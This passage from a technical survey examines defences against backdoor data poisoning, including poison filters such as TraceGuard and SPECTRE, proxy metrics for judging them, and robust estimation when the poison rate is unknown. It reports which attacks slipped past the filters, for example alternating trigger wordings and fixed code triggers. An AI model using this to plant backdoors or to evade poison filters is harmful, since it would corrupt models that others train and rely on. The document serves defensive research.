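Li and colleagues also tested an oracle that was given the exact poison rate and removed that share of the data from the top of TraceGuard's initial ranking. With 50% TokenSwap poison, the oracle and TraceGuard each removed half the dataset. Knowing the rate helped little because the initial ranking was so poor. The oracle caught 51% of the poisons, about what random removal would achieve, and the attack still succeeded 20% of the time after retraining. TraceGuard's refined selection caught 92% and reduced the success rate to 4.4%.

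For a different attack, the Concept-Guided Backdoor, the problem was the rate. TraceGuard caught every poison when the poison rate was 10%, but only 3.4% of them when it was 20%, and the attack then succeeded 90% of the time. The oracle reduced that success rate to 0.01%, so the initial ranking must have been good. Each result at these varied rates comes from a single training run.

A filter can also remove a plausible fraction of the data and still miss most of the poisons. In an attack on image retrieval, TraceGuard removed 10% of the data and caught all the poisons. When the attacker alternated between two wordings of the target text, the filter still removed 10% but caught only 13% of the poisons.

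### Checking a choice without knowing the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate directly. Researchers who know it must still retrain a model for each filter setting they compare. Le and colleagues compared proxy metrics that take less compute, and the best was negative predictive value, the share of retained data that is clean. The share of removed examples that were clean barely predicted the defence's success (rank correlation 0.17).

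Poison recall correlated strongly with success only when poisons were rare. At a 1% poison rate, the correlation was 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for negative predictive value. At 5% and 10%, recall's correlation was close to zero, while that of negative predictive value was still about 0.57.

Negative predictive value is less useful for comparing different triggers. In Le and colleagues' tests at a 5% poison rate, the fixed trigger had the cleanest retained data but was also the hardest to stop. With the best settings that removed 15% of the data, the retained data was 99.67% clean for the variable-renaming trigger, 99.69% for the grammar-based trigger and 99.83% for the fixed trigger. The lowest attack success rates they achieved were 0%, 4.3% and 28%, respectively.

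All these metrics require labels showing which examples are poisoned. A defender can create some by planting poisons with a known trigger in a copy of the dataset. Running the filter on this copy gives the recall and attack success rate for that trigger, and a value of r for the trusted-sample formula. The real attacker may have hidden the poisons better, so the defender should test several triggers, including faint ones and ones with cover images. The planted examples can also change the representations and the ranking. The defender has to leave them out of the final training set.

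A defender who doesn't know the trigger can use the removed examples to test whether the retrained network still has the backdoor. Suppose a filter removes 375 images labelled "deer", of which 250 are trucks with a trigger. The retrained network should classify most of the trucks as trucks if the backdoor is gone, but will still classify nearly all 375 images as deer if it survives. Exclusionary reclassification uses the same idea and also misses clean-label attacks, but here the defender checks the final network. The test also can't distinguish a surviving backdoor from a filter that removed only clean deer, since the network would classify the removed images as deer in both cases.

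The defender can check whether the filter stopped too early by inspecting the examples ranked just below the cut. If a random 100 of the next 375 contain no mislabelled images, the defender can be about 95% confident that at most 3% of the 375, or roughly 11 images, are mislabelled. This check also misses clean-label poisons and any poisons much farther down the ranking.

A fall in accuracy does not reliably show that a filter removed too much clean data. For an attack called Shadowcast, Li and colleagues used the true poison labels to remove every poison and keep every clean example, yet accuracy on the model's normal task fell from 90% to 70%. Against an attack on image retrieval, TraceGuard removed about 5% of the clean data along with the poisons, and performance on the normal task rose from 39% to 50%.

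## Estimating clean statistics without knowing the rate

SPECTRE uses the assumed poison rate both to estimate the mean and covariance of the clean data and to set the number of examples to remove. The estimation is easier, because a defender can often estimate clean statistics almost as accurately as if they knew the true rate. They can do this by comparing estimates made at several assumed rates or by assuming a limit on how much the clean data varies, but neither approach determines how many examples to remove.

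### Comparing estimates at several rates

Most robust estimators have a guarantee only if the assumed rate τ is at least the true rate. The estimate is then within f(τ) of the true value, where f increases with τ.

Jain and colleagues turn any such estimator into one that doesn't need the rate:

1. Choose a grid of assumed rates, starting at the highest rate the estimator can tolerate and dividing by a constant factor each time.
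2. Run the estimator once at each rate.
3. Compare each estimate with the estimates at all larger rates. Two estimates agree if the distance between them is at most the sum of their error bounds.
4. Return the estimate at the smallest rate that agrees with the estimates at every larger rate.

In the following example, the quantity is a single number and the error bound equals the assumed rate, so f(τ) = τ.

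| Assumed rate | Estimate | Distance from estimates at larger rates (largest distance allowed) | Agrees with all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.30 | no larger rate | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 (0.60) | yes |
| **0.1** | **0.05** | **0.25 (0.50), 0.05 (0.30)** | **yes** |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.60 (0.45), 0.80 (0.25), 0.85 (0.15) | no |

The method selects a rate of 0.1 and returns the estimate 0.05.

The error is at most three times the bound the defender would have had at the right grid rate. To prove this, let r be the smallest grid rate that is at least the true rate, and let s be the rate the method selects. At r and every larger rate, the estimates are within their error bounds of the true value. By the triangle inequality, the estimate at r therefore agrees with all those at larger rates, so s is at most r. If s is smaller than r, the estimate at s must have agreed with the one at r, which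 puts them at most f(s) + f(r) apart. The estimate at r is at most f(r) from the true value, so the total error is at most

f(s) + f(r) + f(r) ≤ 3f(r).

A different rule reduces the factor to 2. It draws a ball around each estimate, with the error bound as the radius. It then finds the smallest rate whose ball and the balls for all larger rates share a common point, and returns any such point. The true value lies in every ball from r upwards, so the selected rate is again at most r. The returned point and the true value therefore both lie in the ball around the estimate at r, so they are at most 2f(r) apart. In the example, the first three balls share the interval from −0.05 to 0.15, and the fourth doesn't touch it. Finding a shared point can be hard for some kinds of distance, whereas the first rule needs only pairwise comparisons.

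No method can guarantee a factor below 2. Suppose the grid has two rates. The lower has an estimate of 1 + δ with an error bound of δ, and the higher has an estimate of 0 with an error bound of 1. The true value could be 1 if the lower rate is sufficient, or −1 if only the higher one is. A method with factor c must return a number within cδ of 1 in the first case and within c of −1 in the second. The estimates are the same in both cases, so the method must return the same number. Since 1 and −1 are 2 apart, c + cδ must be at least 2. This means c must be at least 2/(1 + δ), which approaches 2 as δ shrinks to 0.

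The grid adds a small loss because the true rate usually falls between two grid points. Going from 25% to below 0.3% takes 8 runs if each rate is half the previous one, and 48 if the rates shrink by a factor of 1.1. If the error bound is proportional to the rate, the total factor is at most 6 for the coarse grid and 3.3 for the fine one.

### Lepski's method

This rule is a form of Lepski's method, which dates from the early 1990s. Statisticians also use the method when they don't know how smooth a function is. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) had already applied it to a grid of contamination rates, with the same factor of 3, and credits Collier and Dalalyan with using it in robust estimation in 2019. The paper's grid runs from 27.6% down to about 27.6% × √(d/n) for n examples in d dimensions. For 5,000 examples in 100 dimensions, the lowest rate is about 3.9%.

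For a Gaussian mean, the error bound is of order τ√log(1/τ) + √(d/n), where τ is the assumed poison rate. The second term comes from sampling noise and doesn't depend on τ. With 5,000 examples in 20 dimensions, the two terms are equal at a rate of about 3.4%, ignoring constants. Lowering the assumed rate below that improves the bound little.

The same method can instead search over an unknown standard deviation σ of the clean data. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) runs a robust mean estimator with different guesses for σ, aiming for an error of order σ√ε, where ε is the contamination rate. Jain and colleagues' example with unknown spread shows that no method can achieve this error when both σ and ε are unknown.

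### The selected rate is not the poison rate

The proof shows only that the selected rate is no higher than the first grid rate above the true one, and it can be much lower. In the example, the true rate could be 0.2 and the true value −0.1. The returned estimate of 0.05 would then be off by 0.15, well within the guarantee. But a defender who gave SPECTRE the selected rate of 0.1 would remove 750 examples from a class of 5,000. If the class contained 1,000 poisons, at least 250 would remain.

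The selected rate is most misleading when the poisons barely move the estimate. Suppose half the poisons lie three standard deviations to one side of the clean mean and half lie the same distance to the other. Their effects on the mean cancel out, so the estimates at every assumed rate may agree. The method would then select the lowest rate on the grid, however many poisons there were. This is fine for a defender who only wants to estimate the mean, but not for one who wants to use the rate to remove the poisons.

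*Adversarially Robust Topological Inference* (2022) uses Lepski's method to study the shape of data with an unknown number of outliers. It similarly notes that the selected estimate has error of the optimal order but may not be the estimate that the true noise level would have given.

The selected rate doesn't provide an error bar either. The error is at most 3f(r), but the defender doesn't know r, and f(s) may be smaller than the actual error. Cho and colleagues point out that an error bound that depends on an unknown rate can't yield a valid confidence interval.

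### The error bound has to be known

The agreement test compares distances with f(τ), so the defender needs its numerical value, but theorems often give it only up to a constant factor. If the bounds in the example were a quarter as large, the estimates at 0.4 and 0.2 would no longer agree, and the method would return 0.30. If the bounds were six times as large, all four estimates would agree, and the method would return 0.90. The factor of 3 would still hold, but if the true rate were 0.1, it would guarantee only an error of at most 1.8.

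Some bounds have explicit constants. For the median of Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 1, Luo and Gao give a 95% error bound of 2.57 × (1.36/√n + ε) when 1/√n + ε is small. But the median doesn't take the rate as an input, so it doesn't need the grid. The method is useful for estimators whose output changes with the assumed rate, and the bounds for those estimators often have unspecified constants.

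When the error bound depends on the quantity being estimated, a rough first estimate can help. Jain and colleagues use one to estimate the density of connections in a random network. They run the estimator at the highest rate it tolerates, use the result to calculate an upper bound on the error at every rate, and then apply the agreement test.

### Removing as few examples as possible

A defender who knows how much clean data varies can use that instead of the poison rate. For example, a 2017 mean filter removes points until the largest eigenvalue of the covariance is at most 9.

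Liu, Deshmukh and Veeravalli (2020), in *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ0 Minimization*, turned this into an optimisation problem. They give each example yᵢ an indicator hᵢ, equal to 1 if the method removes it and 0 if not. The method looks for a centre x and the smallest number of removals for which

λ_max( Σ (1 − hᵢ)(yᵢ − x)(yᵢ − x)ᵀ ) ≤ c²σ²n.

Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, σ² is an upper bound on the clean variance in any direction, and c is a constant slightly above 1. Methods that need the rate often do the reverse, fixing how much they may remove and then minimizing the variance.

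The clean examples, apart from a few extreme ones, already satisfy the variance limit. The smallest number of removals needed to meet the limit is therefore at most the number of corrupted examples plus a small allowance for the extreme clean ones. It can be much smaller, because the method doesn't need to remove poisons that fit within the limit.

Suppose a class has 5,000 clean examples with a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and 250 poisons that all lie four standard deviations from the clean mean. With c = 1.1, the method can stop after removing about 165 poisons. The other 85 shift the mean by only 0.07, so the estimate is very good. But some attacks on CIFAR-10 worked with 62 poisons, so the remaining 85 could still plant a backdoor.

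Finding the smallest set exactly takes too much computation. Deshmukh, Liu and Veeravalli (2021), in *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions*, let each hᵢ take any value between 0 and 1 and minimise their sum, which is a convex problem. Their algorithm uses the median of each coordinate as the first centre, finds the smallest total removal for that centre, moves the centre to the weighted mean of the remaining examples, and repeats. It begins with a loose variance limit, because the first centre may be far from the true mean, and tightens the limit in each round.

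The algorithm still takes an upper bound on the contamination rate, but the bound can be anything below about 29%, the highest rate the algorithm tolerates. This maximum falls if the defender also ignores every example whose hᵢ exceeds a threshold. The first set of experiments used a threshold of 0.6, which lowers the maximum to about 19.5%. The guarantee therefore doesn't quite cover the tests with 20% outliers, although the method did well in them.

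The theory also requires far more data than a typical class contains. In the 2020 version, the required sample size depends on an error tolerance that the user chooses instead of on the true rate, so it doesn't grow without limit as contamination becomes rarer. It is still about 83 million examples for 20 dimensions and a tolerance of 5%.

### Results on synthetic data and faces

Deshmukh and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, with 10% of the points replaced by two clusters of outliers. The outliers were about as far from the centre as the clean points, so a filter could not identify them by distance alone. The convex version's estimate was 0.013 from the average of the clean points, compared with 0.124 for an eigenvalue filter and 0.429 for the quantum entropy filter. The estimate from a version that favours all-or-nothing removal was 0.006 away.

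They also averaged 100 photographs of human faces mixed with 15 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs. The plain average was a distance of 141 from the average human face, compared with 63 for the eigenvalue filter's estimate and 38 for the convex method's.

These tests used information that a defender would not have. Deshmukh and colleagues calculated σ from the uncorrupted points and tuned each method's settings to minimise its error. A defender would have to estimate σ from trusted clean examples or from the suspect data.

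The quantum entropy filter's stopping rule may also have contributed to its poor result. In a comparison that included both methods, Anderson and Phillips found that this filter consistently performed best on roughly Gaussian data once they corrected its threshold for small samples. With 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, sampling noise alone brings the top eigenvalue to about 1.73, just above the uncorrected threshold of 1.69 for an assumed rate of 10%.

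### Recent work on unknown rates

For Gaussian data with a known covariance, not knowing the poison rate makes almost no difference when estimating the mean. In their 2026 paper on confidence sets, Diakonikolas and colleagues note that a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the best possible error, of order √(d/n) + ε, without being given the rate ε.

They also propose an algorithm for building a confidence set without the rate. It starts with a robust estimate of the mean, then searches for weights on the examples that make the data's averages, variances and higher moments match those of a Gaussian centred there. The search covers moments up to degree m and needs a number of examples and computing steps that grows as d raised to a power proportional to m. The resulting confidence set has a diameter of order

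1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε) + 1/√m.

Halving the last term means using moments of four times the degree. The method assumes that the contamination rate is at most 5%.

More accurate estimates are possible under stronger assumptions about the outliers. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) uses the shifted-mean assumption of Wang and colleagues in many dimensions. Its algorithm can reach any desired accuracy with enough data, which is impossible against arbitrary outliers. But part of the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with 1/a², where a is the desired error, so halving the error raises that part to its fourth power. Wang and colleagues report that in the one-dimensional version of this model, the best possible error has the same order whether or not the rate is known.

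*Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) considers regression in which only the noise contains outliers. Accurate estimates are then possible even if almost all of the noise terms are outliers. The attacks on CIFAR-10 don't meet this restriction either, because a backdoor attacker chooses the inputs as well as the labels.

Covariance estimates matter more for SPECTRE than estimates of the mean. In *Robust Estimation of Covariance Matrices*, Minsker and Wang (2022) propose an estimator that adapts to an unknown share of corrupted examples. It also suits high-dimensional data that varies mostly along a few directions, as representations often do. For whitening, though, the estimate must be accurate relative to the variance in each direction. An error of 1 is negligible in a direction where the clean variance is 289, but not in one where it is 1.

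The table summarises what a defender needs for each approach.

| Approach | What the defender must know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across rates (Jain and colleagues) | the error bound at every assumed rate | an estimate with at most three times the error bound |
| Fewest removals (Deshmukh and colleagues) | a bound on clean variance and a loose upper bound on the rate | an estimate and a weight for each example |
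| Agreement across scales (*Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*) | the contamination rate | an estimate that adapts to the clean variance |
| Moment matching (Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) | the clean covariance, and that the rate is at most 5% | a confidence set for the mean |

### Could SPECTRE use these estimates?

A defender could run SPECTRE's robust estimator at each poison rate on a grid, apply the agreement test, and then whiten the class with the selected covariance. Each run of the estimator produces a Gaussian with an estimated mean and covariance. Total variation distance is one way to compare two of these Gaussians. It is 0 if they are identical and never exceeds 1.

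The unknown constants are a serious obstacle. The theoretical error in this distance is of order τ log(1/τ), which is 0.15 at a rate of 5%, before multiplying by the constant. If the constant were above about 3.3, the bound at 5% would exceed one half, and any two estimates at rates of 5% or more would agree automatically. The defender could choose a smaller constant by experiment, but then the proof would no longer apply. The proof wouldn't cover a class of 5,000 examples anyway, because the estimator's guarantee requires far more data.

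An experiment by Hayase and colleagues shows how much a good covariance estimate can matter. They compared SPECTRE, which whitens the data using a robust covariance estimate, with a version that used the ordinary covariance, which is not corrected for poison. Across 18 attacks with a total of 5,250 poisons, the filter removed 4,070 with the ordinary covariance and 5,211 with the robust one. The difference was greatest for the pixel and periodic attacks with 125 poisons each, where it removed 155 of 500 poisons with the ordinary covariance and 495 with the robust one. Against clean-label attacks, the ordinary covariance did almost as well, with 1,738 of 1,750 poisons removed.

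A moderately inaccurate covariance estimate might still be good enough. If the estimate overstates the clean variance in the poisons' direction by 30%, whitening divides the poisons' distance from the clean mean by √1.3, so poisons that should be four standard deviations away appear about 3.5 away. The error would matter most for attacks that are already hard to detect.

None of these papers tests SPECTRE with a covariance estimate that adapts to an unknown rate. Hayase and colleagues gave their estimator the true rate, and the papers on adaptive estimation measure errors in means, covariances or other statistics, not attack success after retraining. A direct test would change only the covariance estimate and remove the same number of examples each time, so that any change in poison recall came from the ranking.

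Fewest-removals methods could act as poison filters, since they give every example a weight. But they use one variance limit for all directions, which suits unwhitened representations poorly. The clean bird images had a standard deviation of about 17 in their most variable direction, so the limit would have to be at least 17² = 289. Suppose poisons make up 5% of the class and lie 10 units away in a direction where the clean standard deviation is 2. They would raise the variance there from 4 to about 9, well below the limit, so the method would remove nothing even though the poisons are five standard deviations from the clean mean. Whitening would fix this, but it requires an estimate of the clean covariance.

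Even with adaptive whitening, SPECTRE would need an assumed rate to choose the dimensions, choose the target class, and set how many examples to remove at the end. The defender would have to replace the rule for each of these steps or keep guessing the rate.

A defender could replace the final rule with a limit on clean false positives. If whitened clean data were Gaussian in 20 dimensions, 1% of clean examples would have a squared length above 37.6. The defender could discard everything above that value and expect to lose about 50 of 5,000 clean images, whatever the poison rate. If the poisons had the same covariance as the clean data and their mean were 4.3 standard deviations from the clean mean, this cut-off would catch about half of them. Real representations are not exactly Gaussian, so the defender would need trusted clean examples to set the cut-off.
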